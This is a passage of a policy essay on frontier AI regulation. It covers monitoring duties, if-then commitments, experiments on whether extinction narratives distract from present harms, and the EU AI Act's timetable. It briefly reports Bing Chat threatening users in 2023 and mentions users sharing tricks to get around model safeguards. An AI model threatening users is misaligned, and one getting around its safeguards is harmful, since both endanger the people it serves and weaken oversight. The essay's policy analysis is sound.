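The lock-in problem in the model also arises in practice. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined powerful "dual-use" models partly by their size, at tens of billions of parameters. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, pointed out in 2024 that Meta's Llama 3 8B had only 8 billion and so fell outside that part of the definition. It still did better on several tests than Llama 2 70B, an older model that was large enough to qualify. Meta released the smaller model less than six months after the order.

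A poor choice of safety measure could do more damage than a poor definition, because officials might believe the results. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites research finding that many tests meant to measure whether AI systems are harmless mostly reflected the systems' general capability. If a law had required providers to report those scores every year, models might have appeared to become safer when they had only become more capable.

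Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly, in agreement with earlier legal scholars, that rules based on predicting a technology's risks are poorly suited to AI because its risks are so hard to establish before people use it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their later explanation of the essay, warns against "the false comfort of prediction". They prefer resilience, which means preparing institutions to limit the damage from events that nobody foresaw. This is a strong argument against requiring a long list of tests before release, but a weak one against monitoring, because monitoring is how an institution would find out that something unforeseen had happened.

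Legislators could also avoid bad measures by wording the law loosely. Gaske (2023), in *Regulation Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Foundation Models*, argues that a regulator can have only two of three things: innovation, protection against systemic risk and clear rules. He would give up clear rules and make AI providers liable when they could reasonably have used a known technical advance to prevent an injury. But uncertainty about what the law requires also does harm, and a small company may find it harder to bear than OpenAI would.

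The risk of choosing the wrong measure depends on what a monitoring law contains. A duty to report deaths and stolen model weights will probably still make sense in five years, but a duty to publish scores on ten named tests may be outdated within a year. The Code of Practice avoids part of this problem because the monitoring methods it lists are only examples, although its incident categories and deadlines are fixed.

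### Broad coverage and backlash

A duty on present models can cover far more of them than its supporters intend. On a literal reading, the European Parliament's draft of June 2023 covered even GPT-J and T5, two older open models that few people would call dangerous. Providers would have had to bring in independent experts where appropriate, register the model in an EU database and keep its technical documentation for ten years. Some breaches could have led to fines of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover. The duties also applied to models that people gave away, which most hobbyists might have expected to be exempt. The draft left unclear whether someone who adapted an existing model would become a provider.

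Suppose monitoring a small model costs €100,000 and the worst harm it could plausibly cause is €10 million. If monitoring prevents 10 percent of that harm, the duty breaks even only if the chance of harm is at least 10 percent, compared with 1 percent in the first example. The threshold is higher because the harm at stake is a thousand times smaller, while the duty is only a hundred times cheaper. If the chance of harm is below that threshold, a legislature that covers hundreds of such models takes a loss on each one.

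Critics of the draft warned that it would ruin European start-ups and drive foreign companies out of the EU. Negotiators narrowed the duties that December, so nobody can know whether the critics were right. The episode is a good argument for exempting weak models, but it does not show that the strongest current models should also be exempt.

Another argument for waiting is that a premature law may turn people against later rules they would otherwise have accepted. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that people sceptical of catastrophic AI risk came together largely during the 2024 fight over California's SB 1047. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests. Others were scholars who thought the state was exceeding its legitimate authority by limiting people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs about the future, and who found the justifications unconvincing.

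California's experience suggests that the damage need not last. A year after the governor vetoed that bill, the state enacted SB 53, which dropped several of the heavier requirements and kept incident reporting. Legislators may even have learned from the backlash what they could pass.

### Relying on existing law

If a legislature waits, existing laws still apply to AI. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans must still obey lending law, and a hospital that uses one to read scans still answers to health regulators. These officials know the industry and can act without a definition of "frontier model". NTIA noted that several US enforcement agencies had already said their powers applied to AI, for example in cases of discrimination. The United Kingdom has so far relied largely on this approach.

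In a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues quote, Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued for departing from existing rules only once people understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. For example, a criminal who can already find instructions for malware online may gain little from a chatbot that repeats them, in which case a new duty on the chatbot's provider would prevent little harm.

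Marginal risk is a sensible test, but somebody has to collect the evidence for it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who share much of Casado's scepticism, describe "a striking dearth of knowledge" about how criminals and other hostile groups actually use AI. They add that the best-known incident database relies on news reports, so it reflects what journalists chose to cover. No one can calculate marginal risk from that record with much confidence.

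Another gap in existing law is that sector regulators supervise organisations that use AI on customers, patients or borrowers, so an accident during a laboratory's own research may fall outside every sector. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, thinks an AI catastrophe unlikely and would normally rely on sector law. But this gap persuaded him to support requiring AI companies to watch for unauthorised activity by their agents and to report serious incidents involving internal models. He considers these duties more practical and enforceable than broad restrictions on development. He is unsure what a ban on self-improving AI would prohibit, since it might cover a programmer who used a coding agent to tidy up a training system.

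### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by independent experts with guidance from more than 100 others, restates Collingridge's problem for AI as an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities are advancing rapidly, while evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

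Many American politicians and researchers have responded by asking for evidence first. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, made a more careful version of the argument in a 2024 article, writing that risks should meet a high standard of evidence if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". That wording leaves room for measures that commit a government to less. The researchers also called for incident reporting and monitoring, but did not say what regulators should do about either.

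Casper and colleagues reply by distinguishing substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what a company may do with AI, like a ban on an ingredient in the food industry. Process rules govern how the company works, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They argue that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to act now on a process rule that produces evidence. A government may never get proof of danger if it waits for that proof before requiring anyone to look for it.

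"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 measures that governments could adopt without first deciding which risks are real. These include registering frontier models, protecting whistleblowers, publishing regular reports on how people use a model after release, and reporting serious incidents. In February 2025, the paper compared seven jurisdictions: Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. By its count, only the EU had enacted either of the two reporting measures.

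They also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but researchers still find subtler prejudice in the associations such models make. And a run of successes may be weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986.

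The historical comparisons are less persuasive. Casper and colleagues describe how tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation, and they complain that five of the seventeen researchers had undisclosed ties to companies. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not make an argument wrong. Their historical examples are also cases where the danger proved real. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a contrasting case, civilian nuclear power, where the harm fell far short of the catastrophes that many people expected in the 1970s. But the article credits much of that safety record to precautions built into the system, so it does not show that regulators should have waited.

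Casper and colleagues answer two objections to their list. The first is that the duties would be burdensome. They reply that paperwork costs less than restrictions and that leading companies have already promised to do much of the work. They call the cost of registering a few models unnecessarily "practically negligible". This is fair for registration, but less so for continuous monitoring, which has ongoing staff costs. The second objection is that reporting leads to heavier regulation. They reply that it would do so only if people concluded from the reports that heavier regulation was necessary. Companies may still worry that officials will misread the reports, or use them to justify rules they already wanted.

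The claim that all 15 measures are neutral between risks is harder to defend, because an incident-reporting law has to define an incident. California's definition leaves out discrimination and the EU's includes it, so officials in the two places will receive different information about the same models. A process rule can therefore lock in a view of which harms matter, which is some reason to wait. Legislators can reduce the problem by defining incidents broadly and reviewing the definition every year or two. If review cut the lock-in cost in the earlier calculation from €20 million to €5 million, the break-even chance of harm would fall from 3 percent to 1.5 percent, even if the reports contained nothing useful.

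The two camps disagree less about monitoring than their arguments suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor include transparency requirements and the reporting of harmful events among their "no regret" policies, which would help whether or not AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. In a review for the law journal Jotwell, a legal scholar observes that their criticism is aimed at aggressive safety laws such as SB 1047. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, also recommends that governments set up reporting by frontier developers.

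### Monitoring now and restricting later

In its 2024 report on open-weight models, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting the release of model weights, and too little to rule out restrictions in future. A ban would have made the evidence harder to gather, because outside researchers could no longer have studied the models. NTIA therefore advised the government to leave the models available and monitor them closely.

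The plan had three steps: collect evidence, compare it with thresholds officials had set in advance, and act if the risks clearly outweighed the benefits. For each risk, officials would choose one or more warning signs, a threshold for each sign, and a set of possible responses. The signs could be technical, such as an agent's ability to manipulate its surroundings, or social, such as how widely people had adopted a system. The responses could include restricting access to the model or taking steps that didn't involve it, such as controlling dangerous materials more tightly.

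The best early warning would come from closed models, which usually gain new abilities before open ones do. NTIA called this lead time the "policymaking runway". Its length matters because officials can do little once a model that anyone can download has a dangerous ability. If the runway were 12 months and a new rule took 20 months to apply, as the EU's did after the political deal, officials who began work when the ability first appeared in a closed model would be eight months late. To act in time, they would need an earlier warning or a power the legislature had already granted.

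The proposal defers restrictions but not monitoring, so a government that only waits is not following it. The monitoring would take considerable government work, and NTIA admitted that the United States lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them. It wanted officials to encourage audits of closed models and, where appropriate and lawful, to require them. Some of the evidence was to come from test results that President Biden's executive order required some developers to report, but that requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order.

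### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment states in advance what will happen if a model gains a particular capability. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its provider must protect the model's weights to a higher standard before releasing it. According to a press release that AAP distributed, the International AI Safety Report lists such commitments among practical ways to reduce serious failures. NTIA's thresholds and planned responses would amount to a government-run version of these commitments.

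A monitoring duty that begins only when a test shows that a danger exists appeals to people who want to wait, because it places no burden on weak models and doesn't require anyone to guess when strong ones will arrive. People who disagree about whether a capability is near can still agree on what to do if it appears, and companies can plan for a duty whose terms they know. Because the duty depends on evidence of danger, it also answers much of the complaint about speculative rules.

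The arrangement depends on somebody noticing the capability. A monitoring duty already in force can provide the warning needed to trigger restrictions. Noticing the capability is harder when it is supposed to trigger the monitoring duty itself, because that duty is not yet in force. Suppose a provider tests its model every six months, and users find a way to give it a dangerous skill the day after a test. The skill might go unnoticed for almost six months. If the provider then needs three months to set up logs and a reporting team, there may be no proper record of the nearly nine months when people first learned to use it.

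Supporters of if-then rules can reasonably reply that the trigger can be a test, and that testing a model takes much less work than monitoring millions of conversations. A government institute could run the tests, so the result would not depend on the provider's honesty. This should work for abilities that tests can reveal, such as finding flaws in software. It would not work for a trigger such as "criminals have begun to use the model in attacks", which no laboratory test can detect. To detect this, officials would need reports on how people are using models already released.

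A legislature could combine the two by requiring basic tests and incident reports now, and detailed monitoring only once a certain capability appears. That would spare most providers most of the cost. The tests and reports would still be a duty on current models, and they would have to be compulsory because companies have reasons not to write down what they find. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that if an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible fault, an opposing lawyer may later show the email to a jury. Under an if-then law with no duty to test or report, such an email might be the only evidence that a model had crossed the threshold.

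## Whether attention to future risks displaces present harms

Some critics object that talk of future catastrophe takes attention away from present harms such as discrimination, fraud, sexual deepfakes and violations of privacy. If they are right, a duty aimed at extreme risks could leave people worse protected even if every company complied with it. This objection is separate from the arguments for waiting, which concern the cost of a monitoring duty and the risk of measuring the wrong things.

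### Where the claim comes from

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 31 March the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR 2023) posted a reply from the researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They complained that the letter addressed hypothetical risks but none of the harms already under way, such as worker exploitation, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds", which they said encourages people to hold a machine responsible for what its builders have done.

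AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reproduces two objections to talk of an AI doomsday from a June editorial in *Nature*. The first is that talk of an all-powerful machine makes governments compete to develop AI, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and leaves other communities out.

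Other critics object to the term "frontier AI" itself. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, urges readers to reject it as harmful. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) compares the metaphor with the American frontier, where the idea of land up for grabs helped people justify conquest and exploitation. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023) quotes Jack Stilgoe, who took part in the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. He complained that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda", and said that OpenAI had coined the term.

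California's definition depends on a count of operations, so a different word would not change which models the statute covers. Stilgoe's complaint is more serious because it concerns who decides which risks officials discuss.

The distraction claim can mean at least three things:

- The public worries less about present harms after hearing about extinction.
- Legislators give future risks time and money that they would otherwise have given to present harms.
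- Companies use distant risks to put off rules on the products they sell now.

A survey experiment can show what people worry about, but showing what a legislature has neglected requires statutes, budgets and officials' diaries. Proving that companies use talk of future risks to distract from present harms would require their letters, draft bills or meeting notes. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, add that a critic must also show cause and effect. If executives dominate the debate about AI, for instance, the reason may be their wealth, and they would have dominated it even without talk of future risks.

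### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

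One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about its immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that any difference in the answers would come from the content, not the writing.

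In the main questions, respondents rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. If stories about extinction distract people from immediate risks, respondents who read such stories should rate those risks lower. The table shows the effect of reading the headlines about existential risk, which in this debate usually means human extinction.

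| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
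| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually call a value below 0.05 significant. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and that many tests will produce some positive results by luck.

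The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are increases, although only one of those is statistically significant. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly misses the usual cut-off for significance. Someone who believes the distraction claim could fairly cite that fall.

The June experiment was larger and found a small rise in the same rating. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so the true effect was probably between −0.2 and +0.4. That range excludes a fall as large as the one in May, but not a small one. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale.

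In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes the participants as "much more worried" about present risks than about future catastrophes. In the June experiment, participants rated immediate risks higher than existential ones for capability and likelihood, but thought both would have about the same impact if they occurred.

Reading five headlines once is also very different from following the news for three years. A survey respondent can rate every risk as serious, but a legislator with time for one bill has to choose. Some of the experiments asked participants to rank risks, which is closer to choosing, and the May experiment asked about support for AI policies, but the published test of the distraction claim concentrates on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the findings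 count against a simple version of the claim about individuals, but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

### Searches, followers and grants

Swoboda and colleagues also rely on an observational check from late 2023, which looked for signs of distraction without using a survey. It compared public interest and funding before and after spring 2023, when existential risk was suddenly in the news. Uuk, one of Swoboda's six co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

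For Google searches since January 2022, it used a statistical model that allowed for general interest in AI. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with these changes:

| Search topic | Change, in standard deviations | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI | +0.3 | +0.1 to +0.5 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 |
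| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

The results for copyright and AI ethics fit the distraction claim, while the result for the Algorithmic Justice League suggests the opposite. For most of the 14 topics, the effect was too close to zero to support either conclusion. The model could easily give misleading results, because a single event can affect several searches at once. If a newspaper ran a long feature on both extinction and bias, for example, searches for both would rise even if neither topic had drawn attention to the other.

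Well-known critics of AI's present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the news coverage of future risks as before it, and their organisations continued to raise money. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, up from about $114,000 a year under its 2021 grant. The foundation's support for DAIR rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year.

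A sudden collapse in support is unlikely given these figures, but we cannot tell from them what funders would have given if nobody had talked about extinction. Foundations may also take many months to change their priorities, so the data, which end in 2023, could miss a later shift. A group's share of the money can shrink even as its grants grow. If spending on present harms doubled from $10 million to $20 million while spending on extreme risks rose from $10 million to $80 million, the share for present harms would fall from half to a fifth.

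### What legislators have done

Legislators have mostly kept addressing present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on the largest models, but it also covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed several California bills on deepfakes and other fake content. He also vetoed SB 1047, partly because he thought its focus on the largest models overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might do as much damage. Swoboda and colleagues cite both cases and judge the distraction claim "largely unsupported", though they accept that there are some trade-offs.

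A few well-known cases cannot show what legislatures do in general. California enacted SB 53 the year after the veto, so the state has now passed laws on both kinds of harm, but nobody can say how many more discrimination bills it would have passed without SB 53.

Arvind Narayanan, who shares many of the critics' doubts about catastrophic risk, once accepted the distraction claim. When Hoes and Gilardi published their findings in 2025, he said he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He had come to think that AI safety and AI ethics campaigners often benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. His main example was the 2023 executive order.

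The UK's AI Safety Summit is better evidence of displacement. Of its four round tables on risk, three dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers replied that governments could best handle bias, misinformation and lost jobs through existing international and domestic processes. Swoboda and colleagues defend this focus by comparing the event with climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution and habitat loss to other meetings. The defence is reasonable as long as those other meetings take place and produce results.

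According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords considered fears for human existence exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from nearer problems, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and material showing the sexual exploitation of children. But it would not rule out a catastrophe, and it noted that nobody had early-warning indicators for one. The lack of indicators supports the case for monitoring, even though the Lords partly accepted that attention to future risks can displace present harms.

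### What the frontier laws leave out

Under the EU's Code of Practice, every assessment must cover weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks and report serious breaches of fundamental rights, so Maldonado slightly overstates the case in saying that the Code narrows systemic risk to the first four. The table compares how the EU and California treat four harms.

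| Harm | Assessment under the EU Code | Assessment under California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Always, if large-scale | Yes, if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight and the damage could reach the catastrophic-risk line |
| Manipulation of large populations | Always | No |
| Discrimination | Only if the provider identifies it as a systemic risk | No |
| Loss of privacy | Only if the provider identifies it as a systemic risk | No |

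Maldonado considers the narrow scope sensible because discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data belong under separate rules, such as Colorado's statute, California's rules on automated decision-making and Illinois's amendments to its Human Rights Act. These rules apply to how people use a system, regardless of who built the model. She would let the two sets of laws refer to each other but otherwise keep them separate, so that the frontier category does not become "a catch-all".

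The division between frontier law and rules on use suits many harms. An employer's decision to reject an applicant, for example, is easier to examine at the employer than in the model's training records. The division works less well for a fault in the model itself, because rules on use can address it only one employer at a time. A frontier law that leaves out discrimination does not displace attention to it if a strong discrimination law exists alongside, so critics need to examine other laws as well as the scope of the frontier law.

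### The EU's postponed rules

The EU at first seems a good test of the claim about legislators, because its AI Act covers both present harms and future risks. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties on high-risk uses, such as recruitment, until the end of 2027 or later, but the duties on frontier models went ahead. Job applicants will therefore wait longer for the Act's protection against biased systems than ministries will for its protection against cyberattacks.

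If concern about extreme risks had displaced concern about present harms, one would expect this result, but other differences between the two sets of rules could also produce it. The duties on the most capable models fall on perhaps 5 to 15 providers, which deal with one office in Brussels and can follow a single Code. The high-risk rules cover companies, hospitals and public bodies across the Union, and they depend on authorities in every member state and on technical standards for many kinds of product. Far more organisations therefore have a reason to ask for a delay, and preparation can fall behind in many more places. The Act also scheduled the high-risk duties for a later date from the start.

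To show displacement, a critic would need evidence that the Commission had moved staff from high-risk systems to frontier models, or that negotiators had given up one set of rules to save the other. Complaints about unfinished standards or compliance costs would suggest a different cause. The order of the dates fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence for either.

Whatever the reason, the delay to the high-risk duties makes the gap in the frontier rules more important. Maldonado's division of labour assumes both sets of rules are working. Until the high-risk duties apply, people in the EU must rely on older equality and data-protection law, and on whatever providers choose to investigate under the Code.

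### Regulatory debt

A recent criticism of narrow frontier laws in the United States does not depend on dismissing extreme risks. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that governments take on "regulatory debt" when they handle new technologies with laws written for other industries and purposes. They borrow the idea from "technical debt" in software, where each shortcut programmers take to ship a product quickly makes the next change harder.

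Their main example is privacy. In 1973 a federal advisory committee proposed general principles for personal data, including a ban on secret databases and a right to correct one's own record. Congress put the principles into the Privacy Act of 1974 but applied them only to federal agencies. Later laws each covered one sector or followed one scandal. Congress protected video rental records in 1988, for example, after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee. Companies now train AI models partly on data from markets that this approach left largely unregulated, such as social media and data brokers.

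Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that laws for a few frontier companies "may be necessary today" but consider them "wholly incomplete". They want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect data. They argue that without one, each new AI law depends on a capable regulator that does not exist.

The history of US privacy law counts against the simplest version of the claim that attention to future AI risks displaces action on present harms. Congress failed to pass a general privacy law for half a century, and for most of that time hardly anyone in Washington was discussing human extinction by AI. Deregulation and distrust of government explain more of that failure.

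The same history supports a more cautious claim, that a narrow frontier law could use up the opportunity for a broader one if Congress usually passes one narrow law after each scandal and then stops. Ramzanali and Lenhart do not show that this has happened with AI, and the states have been more willing to pass several laws on the same subject. But members of Congress who support frontier monitoring have some reason to ask for privacy and discrimination rules in the same bill instead of trusting that they will follow.

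### Lobbying by AI companies

*Nature*'s editorial claimed that fear of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success attracted both the investment and the concern.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that AI companies warn of extinction to distract people from present harms. Tobacco and energy companies generally played down the dangers of their products, and a company that warns of extinction may face stricter rules immediately. A company could still warn about systems it has not built while playing down faults in those it sells. The researchers agree that this could distract people, but find little evidence that AI companies have consistently done it. They mention that Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate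 pictures from the Gemini model "unacceptable", and that the company took the feature offline.

Some evidence fits the critics' account. The companies that made the White House commitments of July 2023 gained credit for safety without promising to test models already on sale. The commitments' wording benefited them, but it does not show why they chose it or whether they used the commitments to resist a law on present harms.

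Ramzanali and Lenhart describe two recent episodes. Anthropic privately gave lawmakers a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and would have let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. After the draft leaked, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it. In the second episode, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

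In both cases, companies tried to influence regulation out of public view. But Anthropic's draft would have weakened state rules on frontier models themselves, and the report does not describe Zuckerberg citing distant risks when he opposed a regulator. There is little documented evidence that companies use future risks to delay rules on present harms. To prove that they do, a critic would need something like a letter in which a company asks legislators to postpone a rule on discrimination or deepfakes because extinction matters more.

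People in the industry have also made the distraction claim. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, wanted legislators to focus fully on current problems and was sceptical of predictions about future AI. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction an absurd use of people's time. An executive who wants less regulation can use either argument, depending on which law is closer to passing.

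### Can one system serve both concerns?

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, answered *Nature* with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He drew a rough comparison with commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and argued that a risk to the whole species should be at least that small before anyone dismisses it. He also saw no reason to choose between present harms and future risks, since a government has to deal with both, and decisions made now may limit what it can do later.

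The principle is sound, but it can produce the displacement that critics fear if officials apply it mechanically. Suppose they rank risks by expected deaths. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing eight billion people counts as 800,000 deaths, and a one-in-ten-million chance counts as 800. Discrimination that deprives people of jobs but kills nobody counts as zero. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticises this kind of calculation for its "illusion of neutrality". It argues that large hypothetical numbers draw attention away from immediate effects that are harder to count.

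The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* defends thinking ahead, but only about futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they now know about AI and society. Applying this limit to a monitoring duty could reduce the displacement of present harms. The duty would then favour extensions of abilities that models already show, such as finding flaws in software, over guesses about systems nobody can yet describe.

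Work on present harms may also reduce future ones. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 article for *Time*, that solving current problems with AI could help prevent extinction. Monitoring is probably the clearest example. If users share a trick for getting around a model's safeguards, some might use it to make sexual images of classmates and others to write malware. The provider can find both groups by searching the same forums and logs, and one repair may stop both. An anonymous reporting channel or a rule against retaliation will also protect both an employee who has found racial bias and one who has found a dangerous ability.

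Monitoring extreme risks and present harms together should cost less than monitoring them separately. If ten people, each costing €200,000 a year, maintain the logs and investigate extreme risks, a separate team of the same size for present harms would cost another €2 million a year. If sharing the logs and reporting channel meant that only four extra specialists were needed, the added cost would be €800,000 a year.

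Monitoring future risks and addressing present harms don't overlap completely. An expert on pathogens may not be able to recognise unfair treatment of job applicants. Swoboda and colleagues describe another trade-off, in which someone worried about present harms may prioritise removing racist and abusive text from training data, while someone worried about loss of control may think this achieves little.

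Future risks could also displace present harms inside the office that receives the reports. Suppose the office gets 3,000 reports a year and can investigate 1,000. If staff always start with the most catastrophic possibilities, and 1,200 reports concern those, they will never investigate discrimination, even though the law requires companies to report it. A legislature could prevent this by reserving some staff for reports about rights, or by having the office publish how many reports of each kind it investigated.

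### Duties on current models, or no frontier law

People who agree that attention to future risks distracts from present harms can still reach opposite conclusions about a monitoring duty. In its reply to the pause letter, DAIR called for immediate regulation that would make companies document and disclose their training data and model architectures, and hold them accountable for what their products generate. These duties would apply to models already in use, whatever their training compute, and much of the information disclosed would also help assess extreme risks.

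Clegg's version of the argument is a reason against rules aimed at future capabilities. Someone could extend it to oppose every law written specifically for frontier models and rely on rules about uses instead. That conclusion follows only if a frontier law makes rules about uses less likely to be passed or enforced. California's record gives little support to that premise, and the EU's is ambiguous. The premise is more plausible in a legislature that rarely regulates technology, such as the US Congress.

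The claim that future risks distract from present harms weighs most heavily against proposals for a duty that begins only with more powerful models. Officials would have to spend time on definitions and thresholds for systems that do not yet exist, while providers collected no new information about the systems people use every day. Swoboda and colleagues, who reject most of the distraction claim, agree that rules triggered only by future capabilities could in principle distract from current harms, although they had not seen political leaders take that approach.

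The objection that focusing on future risks diverts attention from present harms is weaker against a duty on current models, provided that the law counts discrimination and serious privacy violations as incidents, which California's does not. A frontier AI law with that wider definition can produce evidence about present harms from the day it applies.

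## How the European Union timed its duties

The dates in the EU's AI Act came out of a dispute about whether foundation models should have rules. The Commission's 2021 proposal included no duties for them. In 2025, duties for these models were among the first parts of the Act to apply, and the EU did not delay them when it postponed much of the rest in 2026.

### From no duties to two tiers

In April 2021 the Commission proposed rules for uses of AI, which it expected to pose most of the danger. OpenAI had announced GPT-3 almost a year earlier, but few people outside the industry had used anything like it.

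Parliament's text of June 2023 covered every foundation model, whatever its size. Parliament explained in the preamble that these models are complex and can have unexpected effects, and that companies building on them have no control over how the provider develops them.

Negotiations stalled that November, when France, Germany and Italy came out against binding duties on foundation models. In a joint paper, the three governments argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI and that the Act should not regulate the technology itself. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails. They would face no sanctions at first, but the EU could add them later if companies broke the codes. France had a young company, Mistral, that hoped to compete with OpenAI, and Germany had another,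 Aleph Alpha.

The joint paper in effect postponed enforcement without setting a date for it. Companies would begin work at once, but they would face penalties only if someone showed that the codes had failed, and the paper gave no authority the legal power to investigate whether they had.

The political agreement of 8 December compromised by placing light duties on all providers of general-purpose models and heavier ones, including monitoring, on providers of models above the 10^25 threshold. It kept the code of practice from the three governments' plan and backed it with a legal duty and fines. The Future Society could name only two commercial models above the threshold that month, neither of them European, so Mistral and Aleph Alpha avoided the heavier duties for the time being.

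### Start dates and enforcement dates

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts apply in stages, according to the European Commission. Providers of general-purpose models had one year to prepare, half the time the Act originally gave for most high-risk uses. According to Recital 179, this was because the technology was advancing and being adopted quickly.

Under the same recital, codes of practice were to be ready by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties began. The Commission published the Code on 10 July, so providers had about three weeks with the final text.

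The table shows the main dates after the changes of 2026.

| Rule | Applies from | Models or systems already on the market |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | No general exemption |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Until 2 August 2027, if on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to investigate and fine those providers | 2 August 2026 | Follows the duty |
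| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Until 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | No general exemption |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit | 2 December 2027, moved from 2 August 2026 | Generally covered only if the design changes significantly |
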